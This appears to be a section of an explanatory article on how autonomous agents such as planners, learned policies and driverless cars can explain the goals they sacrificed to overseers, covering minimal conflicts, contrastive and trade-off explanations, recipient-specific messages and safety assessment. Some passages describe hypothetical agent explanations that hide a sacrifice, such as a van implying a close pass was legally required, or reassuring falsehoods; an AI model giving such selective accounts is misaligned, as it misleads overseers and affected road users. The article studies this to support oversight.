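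Minimal conflicts are uninformative when a goal is unachievable by itself, since the conflict then contains only that goal. For such cases, *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) presents a method that breaks the task into a chain of waypoints and reports the earliest one the planner cannot reach. If a robot has to pass seven waypoints and can reach only the first three, an engineer knows to look for the obstacle between the third and the fourth.

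### From an overseer's question to a computed answer

Overseers usually ask why the agent left something out or how they could get it back, rather than asking for minimal conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues collected six types of such questions by interviewing the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Two types apply when the user insists on goals that no plan can achieve together. The other four apply when a plan exists but leaves out a goal that the user asks about. In the table, the first two answers are for a parent who insists on both dinner and the match, and the other four are for a plan that includes shopping and the match but not dinner.

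| Question | What the program computes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is there no plan? | The minimal conflicts among the goals the user insists on | Dinner and the match clash |
| How can I get a plan? | The minimal corrections for those goals | Drop dinner or drop the match |
| Why is dinner not in the plan? | The minimal conflicts between dinner and the goals the plan achieves | Dinner clashes with the match |
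| What if I insist on dinner? | The same conflicts | You lose the match |
| Can I have dinner? | The same conflicts | No |
| How can I have dinner? | The minimal corrections that keep dinner, leaving out goals the plan has already dropped | Give up the match |

The questions "why not" and "how" have nearly the same answer here, but their answers differ in the day trip example. Suppose the plan includes both appointments and the user asks about the trip. The answer to "why not" is that the trip conflicts separately with the dentist and the piano lesson. The answer to "how" is a single correction, which is to drop both appointments. A user who has heard only the conflicts might cancel the dentist and find that the trip is still impossible.

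The program answers "no" to "Can I have dinner?" because it assumes that the user wants to keep everything the plan already achieves. Fouilhé and colleagues base this assumption on sample answers from human planners, who never considered giving up such a goal. The assumption is natural in conversation, but it is risky in oversight. For example, a remote operator who is told that a car can't leave more room for a cyclist may not think to ask whether it could do so by arriving two minutes later.

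The program may also find no conflict. In that case, the agent could have achieved the missing goal without compromising the others, but the planner didn't include it. An overseer should treat this as a mistake in the plan.

### Language models translate and a planner computes

The six questions are precise, but people don't phrase them precisely. "Do I have time to buy shoes?" is a "can" question about the shopping goal. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore put language models between the user and the planning software, with four separate jobs:

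- A question translator identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns.
- A goal translator turns new wishes into temporal logic. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula stating that the children are never at the store.
- An explanation translator puts the computed conflicts and corrections into everyday language.
- A question suggester proposes up to three questions, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any.

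All four run on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. A separate program, built on the conventional planner Fast Downward, calculates the conflicts. It sends both the conflicts and the corrections to the explanation translator, so a user who has asked "why" can then ask "how". Before the answer appears, the interface shows how the translator interpreted the question, so the user can catch a mistake.

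Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91 of them. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Most errors were of two kinds. Sometimes the translator asked for a clarification it didn't need, which only wastes time. The more worrying error was treating a new question as a follow-up and passing it straight to the explanation translator, which then has to answer without a fresh computation.

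The 91% covers only one step of the process. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the goal translator during their study so that all participants worked on the same task, and they did not measure whether the final explanations were correct. Even if the computation is correct, the language model can misstate the result. If the program returns the correction "dentist and piano lesson" and the model writes "dentist or piano lesson", the user gets fluent but wrong advice. Storing the computed sets next to the sentence would at least let an investigator find the mistake.

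Fouilhé and colleagues justify the division of labour by arguing that language models cannot plan reliably on their own. That argument is quickly becoming weaker, and one of the two studies they cite for it is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better argument is that the planner's answers come from the same model of the task that produced the plan. Even a language model that planned very well could give a plausible reason unrelated to how the agent made its choice.

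### Goals that the agent can meet to a lesser degree

A robot that takes five minutes to cross a building instead of four has compromised on punctuality, not abandoned it, so listing punctuality as a sacrificed goal would be misleading. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) explains such compromises by comparing the robot's plan with other plans it could reasonably have followed. The robot's planner uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. The planner multiplies each objective by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the plan with the lowest expected total.

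The explanation starts with the plan's expected value on each objective separately. Some objectives have natural units, such as minutes or the number of collisions, but others, such as how much the robot intrudes on people in their offices, do not. A total of "7 intrusiveness points" would be meaningless, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be very intrusive, somewhat intrusive or not intrusive at all.

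Next, the program looks for alternatives by requiring the planner to improve one objective at a time by a certain amount while keeping the cost of the others as low as possible. Each resulting plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A sentence template then states what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the improvement was not worth the loss under the planner's priorities. If no plan can improve an objective, the explanation states that its value is already the best possible.

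*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives an example in which a robot chooses a route that takes 5 minutes with 0.2 expected collisions over a more direct one that takes 4 minutes with 0.4 expected collisions. The direct route is also more intrusive, but the table omits this to keep the arithmetic simple. The other two routes and the weights are invented.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Cost at 1 point per minute and 10 per collision |
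|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 5 | 0.2 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Cautious | 7 | 0.1 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| Cluttered | 6 | 0.3 | 6 + 3 = 9 |

The cluttered route is slower than the chosen one and causes more collisions, so it would be worse however time and collisions were weighted, and mentioning it wouldn't help explain the choice. The explanation would compare the chosen route with the other two: "The direct route would save one minute but raise the expected collisions from 0.2 to 0.4. The cautious route would lower them from 0.2 to 0.1 but take two minutes longer. Neither improvement was large enough to justify the drawback."

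An overseer can use these two comparisons to estimate the robot's priorities without seeing its weights. The planner rejected a route that would save one minute but add 0.2 collisions, so it weights a collision more heavily than 5 minutes of delay. It also rejected a route that would take two minutes longer but avoid 0.1 collisions, so it weights a collision less heavily than 20 minutes of delay. An office manager who thinks a collision is as bad as an hour's delay now knows that the robot's weights are wrong. Under her priorities, the cautious route would have a penalty of 13 points and the chosen route 17.

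"Not worth it" only restates the weights in words, so this explanation too should include who set them.

The method also depends on how much improvement the program requires. If any improvement is enough, it may find a route that takes 4.9 minutes with 0.215 expected collisions. An engineer could learn from that comparison that the planner treats a collision as worse than 6.7 minutes, a tighter limit than before. But Sukkerd and colleagues point out that comparing nearly identical plans may not help users understand the trade-off. They suggest setting a larger improvement as a soft target, so that the program can still return a smaller one. With a strict target of 3.5 minutes, no route in the table would qualify, and a careless explanation might then present 5 minutes as the best possible time.

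Overseers can also propose alternatives. In the approach Garlan describes, "why not route B?" becomes a constraint, and the planner looks for the best plan that satisfies it. The constraint can be a temporal formula, such as one that makes the robot wait until somebody has moved an obstacle. The explanation then describes what would get worse under the new plan, and the overseer can add another constraint and ask again. If no plan fully meets the constraint, the planner looks for one that meets as much of it as possible.

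### When the agent has learned its behaviour

All these methods need a planner that can produce a different plan on request. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards through trial and error, is usually a neural network that turns observations into actions, with no list of goals to drop one at a time.

Developers can make the problem easier by keeping the rewards for different objectives separate during training. Standard reinforcement learning combines them into one number, but *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps them separate so that ethical trade-offs stay visible. Developers can then measure how well a policy does on each objective and compare it with policies trained for other priorities, much as Sukkerd and colleagues compare plans. However, these measurements don't show which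 parts of the agent's behaviour produce the trade-off.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, try to find out by removing one behaviour at a time. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy under several settings of the priorities and record what it does.
2. Cut the recordings into short, overlapping segments and convert each segment into a list of numbers that represents the behaviour in it.
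3. Group similar segments into clusters.
4. Train a copy of the policy on all the recordings, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. Compare how well the copies do on each objective.

One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot whose objectives are speed and saving energy. With equal priority on both, the copy trained without cluster 0 scored 34% higher on speed and 15% lower on saving energy than the copy trained on everything. Leaving out cluster 2 had the opposite effect, with speed down 29% and energy saving up 11%. Images of the robot fit these figures: it takes small, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer, faster strides in cluster 2. An overseer can therefore conclude that the robot saves energy by hopping, and that it gives up speed to do so. (The paper's discussion section has the effect of cluster 0 the wrong way round, but its table and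 images agree with each other.)

Rajapakse and colleagues look for clusters whose removal helps one objective and harms another, because a removal that harms both may only mean that the copy had too little to learn from. But a removal can also harm both objectives because the cluster served both. For example, the objectives of their simulated four-legged robot, Ant, are to travel far in two perpendicular directions, and leaving out a cluster of fast diagonal movements reduced both distances by 13 to 14%. The scores they use to rank clusters are not comparable across robots, because the figures for HalfCheetah leave out the priority weights that the figures for the other robots include.

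A more basic limitation is that the method explains a copy of the policy. With equal priorities, the copy of the HalfCheetah policy was about 10% slower than the original, and in one setting the copy of a swimming robot's policy was 36% faster. The copies learn from recordings, so a copy that has seen fewer slow hops will run faster. The change in speed is good evidence of what the hops contribute to the result, but not of why the original network chose to hop at a particular moment. Rajapakse and colleagues report a single figure for each copy, with no spread across training runs, so differences of a few percent could be chance. When they gave speed three times the priority of energy, no removal changed either score by more than 5%.

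Each cluster also needs its own round of training. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, avoid most of this training. They train one policy on all the data, then estimate how it would change if it had learned from only some of the data. They repeat the estimate for many random selections of data and fit a statistical model that predicts performance for any selection. The same procedure works with objectives in place of data. That version is more relevant to overseers because it can estimate, for example, how the policy would perform if its developers had never rewarded it for saving energy.

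Their model can also capture interactions, such as two objectives that have little effect separately but a large effect together. Removing one item at a time would miss these. Zhang and colleagues report that their estimates correlate about 50% better with the true effects than those of earlier methods, but the advantage over the best earlier method varies a lot. The correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.41 on grid-world tasks, from 0.71 to 0.80 on robot-arm tasks, and from 0.16 to 0.91 on an artificial problem designed to contain interactions. The method is therefore most useful when objectives interact strongly, and an overseer should not rely on a single estimate in a setting like the grid world.

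The same paper introduces a measure of how strongly objectives conflict. It compares the situations and actions that occur under the best policies for different priorities. If those policies all behave alike, the measure is 0, and the same behaviour can serve every priority. If two policies have nothing in common, it is 1. With more than two policies, it can exceed 1. In a test with two goals, the measure rose from 0 to 0.74 and then to 1 as the researchers moved the goals apart. Zhang and colleagues use it to predict how hard a policy is to learn. It could also help overseers decide which policies to examine first for sacrifices.

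### Choosing which sacrifices to report

Even when a program can compute every conflict, people may not want to read them all. Ten separate pairs of clashing goals produce ten minimal conflicts but 1,024 minimal corrections, because each correction gives up one goal from every pair. In the main task Fouilhé and colleagues gave participants, 19 family activities produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Nineteen goals can produce as many as 92,378 minimal conflicts.

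Computing the conflicts also takes time. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a planning assistant for a fire chief, who can propose changes to its plan. In one example, the chief asks to send both small and big engines, and to both post on social media and address the press. The model of the task allows only one action from each pair. Finding these two conflicts took about 30 seconds, which is acceptable for a fire chief at a desk, but a moving car would need answers prepared in advance. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all their conflicts beforehand, which meant fixing the list of goals.

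RADAR-X offers three ways to continue. It can present each conflict and let the chief choose a side. It can list the largest achievable combinations of the requested actions, here four. Or it can choose by itself and return the plan that keeps as many of the requested actions as possible. This last option is the least work for the chief, but all four combinations keep two actions, so the number kept doesn't show which is best. The assistant kept the small engines and the press address. As Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge, the chief may have cared more about the other two.

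Another way to shorten the list is to report only what is relevant to the current plan. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, use an example in which two trucks with little fuel deliver five packages. The user has eleven wishes, including deliveries, routes and which packages should travel together. These produce ten minimal conflicts, and resolving them all means dropping at least four wishes. When the user asks why the blue truck doesn't visit the café, the tool shows only the clashing wishes that the current plan fulfils. The sample answer is that a visit would mean either not delivering package 3 or putting packages 2 and 3 in different trucks.

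However, the minimal conflict behind this answer also includes delivering package 4 to the packing station, so the answer is correct only if that delivery has to happen. If it is negotiable, the user could give it up and have the café visit, package 3 and the shared truck. Fouilhé and colleagues' later rule is safer because it uses only conflicts in which the plan achieves every goal except those the user asks about, and it keeps all of those achieved goals in the answer.

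Eifler and Hoffmann also suggest reporting only the conflicts that involve the user's latest changes. If the previous set of goals was achievable, this filter leaves nothing out, because every conflict must involve a new goal. But if the previous set was unachievable, the filter hides the older conflict, and the user may fix the new one and still have no plan.

An explanation chosen from several true ones can still hide an important sacrifice. Suppose a delivery van catches up with a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. Its goals are to arrive on time, to stay behind the line and to leave the cyclist plenty of room. It can achieve any two of these but not all three. The van squeezes past, and the cyclist complains. The van could have left more room either by crossing the line or by arriving late. If the explanation mentions only crossing the line, the close pass seems necessary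 to obey the law. Mentioning the option of arriving late shows that the van put its schedule ahead of the cyclist's safety.

Choosing the shortest answer would not prevent this, since each correction contains only one goal. Ranking the corrections by importance would prevent it if the program had the ranking. Fouilhé and colleagues' system doesn't, because only the user knows how important each goal is. An autonomous agent must already have some ranking, so its developers could require every explanation to include the least important goal the agent could have given up instead. For the van, this would be punctuality.

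For goals that can be met to different degrees, Sukkerd and colleagues keep the list short by presenting at most one alternative per objective. Three objectives produce at most three comparisons, but there may be a very large range of other possible compromises. In the second half of Garlan's talk, Rebekka Wohlrab presents a way to summarise the whole range by grouping plans into families such as "the fast" and "the balanced". A decision tree then identifies the choices that separate these families, such as whether the robot passes through a particular location.

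No selection method can report the sacrifice of a value that the objectives leave out, such as the drone ship's duty to the sailor. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a submarine that collects treasure and has to balance the treasure's value against the time it takes. On the paper's map, two policies can score almost the same on both objectives although one goes left and the other goes right. If the waters on the left are closed to the submarine, this difference is crucial, but the scores don't reflect it.

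Their method records how each policy behaves and flags pairs with similar scores but very different behaviour. It also found such pairs for a simulated hopping robot, where one policy lunges forward and the other stays upright. The method cannot determine whether a difference matters. Someone who knows that the waters are closed has to look at the two routes and add an objective for staying out before the scores will show which policy violates it.

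## Deciding what each overseer needs to be told

For the delivery van that squeezed past the cyclist, a program can compute which goals clashed, what else the van could have done and what each alternative would have cost. Nobody needs all of this. The cyclist wants to know why the van came so close, and the fleet's engineer wants to know whether its other vans will do the same. Schwammberger and colleagues list five things to settle before writing an explanation for either of them. For the cyclist, they might be:

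- What to explain: the van passed her with too little room.
- The context: a narrow road, a solid centre line and a van that was running late.
- The recipient: the cyclist.
- The purpose: she has to decide whether to complain, and about what.
- The means: a written reply, since the van has gone.

Under their definition, an explanation is information that makes the first item understandable to the recipient for the given purpose. The same text can therefore explain something to one person but not to another. The engineer would need to find out whether punctuality outranks cyclists' safety across the fleet, and a log file would help more with that than a letter.

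An explanation should help an overseer make her decision, but it is easy to aim for trust instead. One of Schwammberger and colleagues' examples is a message that tells passengers why their car is swerving, so that they trust its decision more. A reassuring falsehood could increase their trust as well as the truth could.

### What each recipient can use

| Recipient | What they need to know | What they can do with it |
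|---|---|---|
| Driver | That she must act, what the hazard is and how many seconds she has | Take the wheel, brake or override the automation |
| Remote operator | What stopped the car, which manoeuvres are open, what each would sacrifice and how long the choice lasts | Approve a manoeuvre, specify another or deactivate the car |
| Engineer | The car's beliefs and their sources, the ranking of its goals, the rejected alternatives and how often the conflict occurs | Change the perception software, the ranking or the VODD |
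| Accident investigator | Where the car's beliefs differed from the facts, what else it could have done, who authorised the sacrifice and what the other vehicles did | Establish the cause, assign responsibility and recommend changes |
| Affected road user | Beforehand, the car's next move. Afterwards, which goal the car put ahead of her safety or comfort | Keep clear, complain, or report a conflict that the car did not detect |

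Schwammberger and colleagues divide the content in a similar way, though they argue from examples and did not interview any of these people. They would tell a cyclist mainly what the car will do next. That is enough for someone about to ride in front of it, but the same cyclist has different questions an hour later. Schwammberger and colleagues would give the police everything that the passenger, the cyclist and the developer receive, along with information about the other vehicles. With that much material, the few facts that settle who was at fault could be hard to find, so an investigator would still need a short summary.

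Researchers know less about what road users and passengers want. In interviews for *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), researchers asked cyclists whether they would like a sign or marking to distinguish automated vehicles from normal ones. Knowing that a vehicle is automated is a more basic need than knowing why it made a manoeuvre. For passengers, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (2026) treats whether and how they should learn that a remote operator is affecting their journey as an open question. Passengers who can set preferences have at least one good reason to be told more, because they may want to change a setting if the car broke off a manoeuvre or took a risk because they had asked it to hurry.

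### Beliefs, desires and valuings

The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain deliberate actions with three kinds of reasons: beliefs, desires and what he calls valuings. A valuing expresses a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that gives the same kinds of reasons for what a software agent did. In software, a desire is a goal and a valuing is a preference for one option over another. When car A waited because it gave B's speed more weight than its own goals, the reason was a valuing.

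In their example, an academic called Jo is visiting a university and wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. His colleague Ann has a good machine in her office, which he can use only if she is there. A shop sells very good coffee. The program stores these options as a goal tree, with the goal at the top, the options below it and the individual actions at the bottom. To explain an action, it collects reasons from the tree:

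- Desires are the goals that the action served.
- Beliefs are the conditions that made the chosen option possible, and the unmet conditions that ruled out other options.
- Valuings are the preferences that decided between options when more than one was possible.

If Jo goes to the shop while Ann is out, the program's explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The program can also explain trade-offs. If Jo chooses the kitchen even though quality matters most to him, the explanation can be that he accepted worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

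In a first survey, 109 people recruited online ranked five explanations of Jo's choice. They preferred a specific comparison ("better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop") and a general claim combined with a belief ("This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money"). The general claim alone did worst in two of the three groups, but not in the group where Jo had gone to the shop and the claim was true. An explanation of a value conflict that calls the chosen option the best should therefore also compare it with the others or give the belief that ruled them out.

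*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) tested a different scenario on 74 people, many recruited through university lectures and emails. A phone assistant buys a bus ticket for a user who usually walks or cycles home, and the user asks why. Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people preferred it by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Including a statement that one action was necessary for the next, such as buying a ticket in order to board the bus, cut the odds by about two thirds, but only the longest of the five explanations had such a statement, so its length may explain the drop.

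The factor of 11 is partly due to the scenario. The explanation included the beliefs that the user had money and that no bicycle was available. These explain why the assistant could choose the bus and could not choose cycling, but not why it rejected walking, which requires neither money nor a bicycle. Only the valuing explains that. The bus was faster than walking, and the assistant assumed that speed mattered most to the user. People may have preferred valuings simply because the other explanations didn't cover why the assistant rejected walking. Value conflicts are similar, because several options are possible and only a ranking separates them. The valuing also reveals the assumption about the user, who can correct it if she would rather have had the exercise.

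### Why this and not that

In a 2019 review of research from philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller concluded that most "why" questions implicitly ask why one thing happened rather than another. He also concluded that people expect a few selected causes instead of a complete list, and that the right selection depends on what the listener already knows. A contrastive explanation, which explains why the agent did one thing rather than a named alternative, makes the selection easier because the program can leave out every reason that applies equally to both.

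Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, adds this filter to the coffee program. Suppose Jo fetches his own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. If someone asks why he fetched his card, the full answer contains six reasons:

- He wanted kitchen coffee.
- A staff card was available.
- His own card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- He preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.
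- He preferred using his own card to borrowing one.

If someone asks why he fetched his own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only the third and last reasons remain. The program produces this contrastive explanation by finding the lowest point in the tree where the two actions separate and removing the reasons for choices made above it. In a test on 1,000 random trees, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

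Winikoff then tested both kinds of explanation on people. Of the 161 people who responded, 104 remained after he excluded those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. This left about 35 in each of three groups. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and the third none.

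Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones (medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone), but not significantly more than no explanation. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others, with no clear preference in the other two. The contrastive group felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios. With six separate tests at the usual threshold, at least one would look significant by chance about a quarter of the time.

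More surprisingly, in the two scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, those who received it were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who received no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex. A full explanation may also give people more to disagree with, which would be useful if the decision was bad. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it treats both systems as trustworthy. But it does show that asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to predict how it will affect them.

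Contrastive explanations may help more when someone has to assign responsibility. Winikoff cites an experiment on autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That task is close to an investigator's job.

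An explanation's benefit depends on whether it addresses the alternative that the person has in mind. In one pancake scenario, the explanation covered why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which someone surprised by the timing would want to know. When the question names no alternative, Winikoff's program covers all the possible ones, which makes the answer longer. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) describes a dialogue in which the agent and the person tell each other, step by step, what each thinks happened. This takes too long for a driver, though an engineer would have time for it.

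*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) includes an example with a similar mismatch. A car is about to change lane when another vehicle cuts in, and the car brakes hard. The sample explanation is that the car first intended both to change lane and to stay safe, then put safety first and stopped. But the car might also have put safety first by slowing down smoothly. A passenger whose seat belt has just locked wants to know why the car braked so hard, and the priority alone does not explain that.

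A contrastive explanation can also hide a sacrifice. Suppose the delivery van first chose to pass the cyclist instead of waiting behind her, and then chose to stay inside the centre line instead of crossing it. If she asks why it didn't cross the line, Winikoff's filter removes the first choice, because the van passes her whether or not it crosses. She is told that crossing was illegal, which is true, but not that the van put its schedule first. For questions about a sacrifice, the program should keep any earlier choice at which the agent could have avoided the harm.

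### Three requirements for human recipients

Schwammberger and colleagues set three requirements for explanations to people, each in response to a difficulty.

Explanations need to be clear and simple because people have limited attention and memory. If a cyclist on a ramp is about to join the road in front of a car that cannot stop in time, "Don't merge!" takes her less effort to understand than a sentence that includes the reason. Schwammberger and colleagues cite the classic estimate that working memory holds about seven items, give or take two, and fewer under stress. That limit is too high for a warning. The six reasons for fetching a staff card would fit within it, but a cyclist approaching a junction could not use that many. But "Don't merge!" is an instruction that barely meets Schwammberger and colleagues' definition of an explanation, and it works only if the cyclist is willing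 to obey a car without knowing why.

An explanation should be relevant and well timed because the situation keeps changing. While a self-driving car is swerving, a passenger may need only a few words about the obstacle, whereas a regulator may need a detailed report afterwards. Relevance also limits how far an engineer should simplify, and a sensible test is to leave out a fact only if the recipient would act the same way without it.

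The third requirement, that an explanation fit the stakeholder, responds to two difficulties. Recipients differ in knowledge and preferences, and even the car's developers don't understand how some of its components work. Choosing the right content for each person solves only the first difficulty. If nobody knows why a trained network missed a pedestrian, nobody can tell the engineer the reason, however they word the explanation.

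### One conflict explained three times

A hypothetical case shows how the relevance test works. A driverless car is stuck behind a lorry on a road with a solid centre line. A cyclist is approaching in the other lane, and the passenger has a train to catch. The car's VODD allows it to make a passenger late, but not to cross the line without permission. The car has stopped and contacted its technical supervisor.

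The cyclist sees three words on a display at the front of the car:

> Waiting for you

She can see the lorry, so the message leaves it out. Knowing about the passenger's train or the call to the supervisor would not change what she should do. She only needs to know that the car will not pull out in front of her.

The supervisor receives a longer message:

> A lorry is blocking the lane. It seems to be parked, because it has not moved for 90 seconds and the camera shows nobody in the cab. The car can cross the solid line for 25 metres after a cyclist has passed (2 minutes late), turn back (11 minutes late, passenger misses train), or wait (delay unknown). The car is safe where it is, but it must leave within 4 minutes for the passenger to catch the train.

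The message omits the weights of the car's goals, because the supervisor is making the choice and is not bound by them. It also omits options that are worse in every respect, such as a longer detour. It keeps the evidence that the lorry is parked, since crossing would be a mistake if the lorry were about to move.

She approves the crossing. As the car draws level, the lorry pulls out and the two vehicles scrape each other. An investigator later reads:

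> At 8:14 the car stopped behind a lorry. At 8:16 its software classified the lorry as parked, because it had not moved for 90 seconds and the camera showed nobody in the cab, but the driver was in the cab, leaning below the window. The software predicted that the car could not both stay behind the solid line and reach the station on time. Its VODD did not allow it to cross the line without approval, so it offered the supervisor three options: cross, turn back or wait. She approved crossing, which sacrificed the goal of staying behind the line. The car let a cyclist pass and pulled out. At 8:17 the lorry moved off without signalling. The car braked but still made contact with it. If the car had waited, the lane would have been clear at 8:17, in time for the train.

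The last sentence changes the verdict because it shows that the agent was mistaken in seeing a conflict between the line and the train. Waiting would have met both goals. Nobody could have told the supervisor this at 8:16, but an investigator needs it to tell a bad ranking from a bad belief. The account leaves out the passenger's name, which has no bearing on the cause, and the raw sensor recordings, which the investigator can request separately. It also leaves out how the network detects people in cabs, which is a question for the engineer who has to prevent the same error.

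### Whether an operator needs reasons at all

Somebody could object that even the supervisor's message is too long. To decide what the car does next, she needs the options, their consequences and the time left, but not an explanation of how the car reached its view. Each extra sentence takes time to read, and a persuasive reason might stop her from checking the camera picture herself. German law is close to this position, since it requires the car to send proposed manoeuvres with data on the situation.

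Lists of what operators need usually include reasons as well. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of controlling automated vehicles remotely at road works, adopts three requirements from an earlier study by Tener and Lanir: emphasise the reason for the takeover, give information about the road, and suggest what to do. The first requirement makes sense because, as Tener, Lanir and Boker (2025) describe, a car can summon an operator when it meets a difficulty, and she then has to evaluate circumstances she may not have been watching.

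These lists are weak evidence, though. Tener and Lanir studied remote driving, and *Introducing ROADS* adapted their requirements to remote assistance, in which the operator doesn't steer. People also ask for a lot when they don't have to choose. In another study that *Introducing ROADS* summarises, 18 interviews produced 80 requirements, which industry participants then helped reduce to 20. Feedback on an interface for a public transport control centre included complaints about overwhelming information.

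Much of the disagreement comes from using "reason" for two different things. The first is a belief that an option depends on, such as the belief that the lorry is parked. A supervisor who sees only "cross, turn back or wait" has no cue to question that belief. If the message mentions the empty cab, she can zoom in on the cab or look for brake lights. The second is the ranking that made the agent prefer one option. She doesn't need the ranking if the car only lists options. Once the car recommends one, she needs to know what the recommendation is based on, or she may mistake the fastest option for the safest.

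A list of consequences also reflects values. The message to the supervisor gives each delay in minutes but omits the risk that the lorry moves off, because whoever designed it decided that lateness was worth reporting and this risk wasn't.

What an overseer needs to be told also depends on their role. A driver with four seconds left has no use for reasons, and even a list of options may be too much for her. An investigator looks at the choice after it has been made and mostly needs the reasons for it. The operator of a stopped car is a harder case, because he has a minute or two. No study seems to have directly compared operators who are told the car's beliefs along with its options and operators who are told only the options. Researchers could do this by making the car's belief wrong in half of the cases, then measuring how many bad manoeuvres each group approves and how long each group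 takes to decide. Until then, including the belief seems the better default for a stopped car, because reading one more sentence takes a few seconds and approving the wrong manoeuvre can cause a crash.

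## Designing an explanation that lowers risk

An explanation can help a person judge an agent's decision, and it can also make a crash less likely if it reaches someone whose next action affects the risk. In the earlier case of the obstacle and the crash barrier, if car A explains in time that it has to pull out, the oncoming car B may move toward the edge of the road and leave a gap.

*Explain It for Safety* (Schwammberger and colleagues, June 2026) proposes treating such a message as a safety measure, like an airbag. In the standards the paper follows, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a manufacturer has to show that its safety measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This test is harder to pass than a test of whether the recipient understands the message, because a message that is perfectly clear to B's passengers still fails if B doesn't move over.

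They settle on explanations by ruling out other ways to lower the risk. The manufacturer can't control what lands on the road, and keeping the car off every road where something might land would leave it few places to drive. Airbags and similar protection have little room for improvement, and better braking may not help when the obstacle is too close. That leaves the swerve, whose risk depends on B's behaviour, which a message can change. The list of alternatives is slightly incomplete, since A could also drive more slowly wherever it can't see far ahead.

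### The four-step assessment

Engineers carry out the assessment during design, after a hazard analysis has identified dangerous conflicts. They treat each conflict as a game between A and B. The idea comes from a business strategy method in which a company analyses its market as a game and looks for ways to change the game in its favour. Here, the engineers change the game by giving A one extra move, which is to explain itself.

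1. Identify resolutions. The engineers look for safe outcomes that an explanation might bring about. Each resolution states what A does, what B does, and how confident the manufacturer must be that B will do it. In the obstacle case, A enters the other lane without a collision, B keeps to the right-hand side of its lane, and the required confidence is some value X.
2. Characterise the other party. The engineers list the kinds of road user that B could be, with the actions, goals and beliefs of each and how cooperative it is.
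3. Find the hazardous kinds. For each kind, they estimate how likely B is to do its part without an explanation. A kind is hazardous if the risk is too high under every resolution.
4. Test an idealised explanation. They add the explanation to the game and estimate the risk again. If it is now tolerable, they go on to design a real message. If not, they look for a different safety measure.

An idealised explanation from A to B is honest and assumes that A knows its own beliefs, goals and plan, that B can add the information to its own picture of the situation without contradiction, and that explaining takes no time. No real message meets all three assumptions, but engineers can use the ideal as a first test. If even a perfect explanation would leave the swerve too dangerous, they can drop the idea before they build anything. Otherwise, they still have to replace each assumption with a requirement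 that a real car can meet.

The second step also affects what A should tell B. If B's choices don't follow from what it knows and wants, Schwammberger and colleagues consider explanations unsuitable. If A leads and B follows, A can tell B what to do. If B leads, A should describe the problem and leave the choice to B. In the obstacle case neither car leads, so B probably needs both the instruction and the description of the problem. It can't see why it should move over unless it knows about the obstacle, and it has no time to work out A's plan.

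### Which oncoming cars would respond

Schwammberger and colleagues consider four kinds of oncoming car: an automated car from A's own manufacturer, an automated car certified under a common code of behaviour, an uncertified automated car, and a car with a human driver.

The hypothetical common code would guarantee that a certified car's top goals are saving lives and being helpful. Such a car will probably try to make room for A without being asked, but it may notice A too late. An explanation from A gives it more time to react. A car from A's own manufacturer has the same goals, and A can word its message to that car more easily because it knows how the car's software represents the situation.

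Nobody has guaranteed the goals of an uncertified car. It might be speeding and ignoring A, and it might accept severe damage as long as it can keep functioning. Even a perfect explanation may then change nothing, because the car already has the information it needs and gives it little weight.

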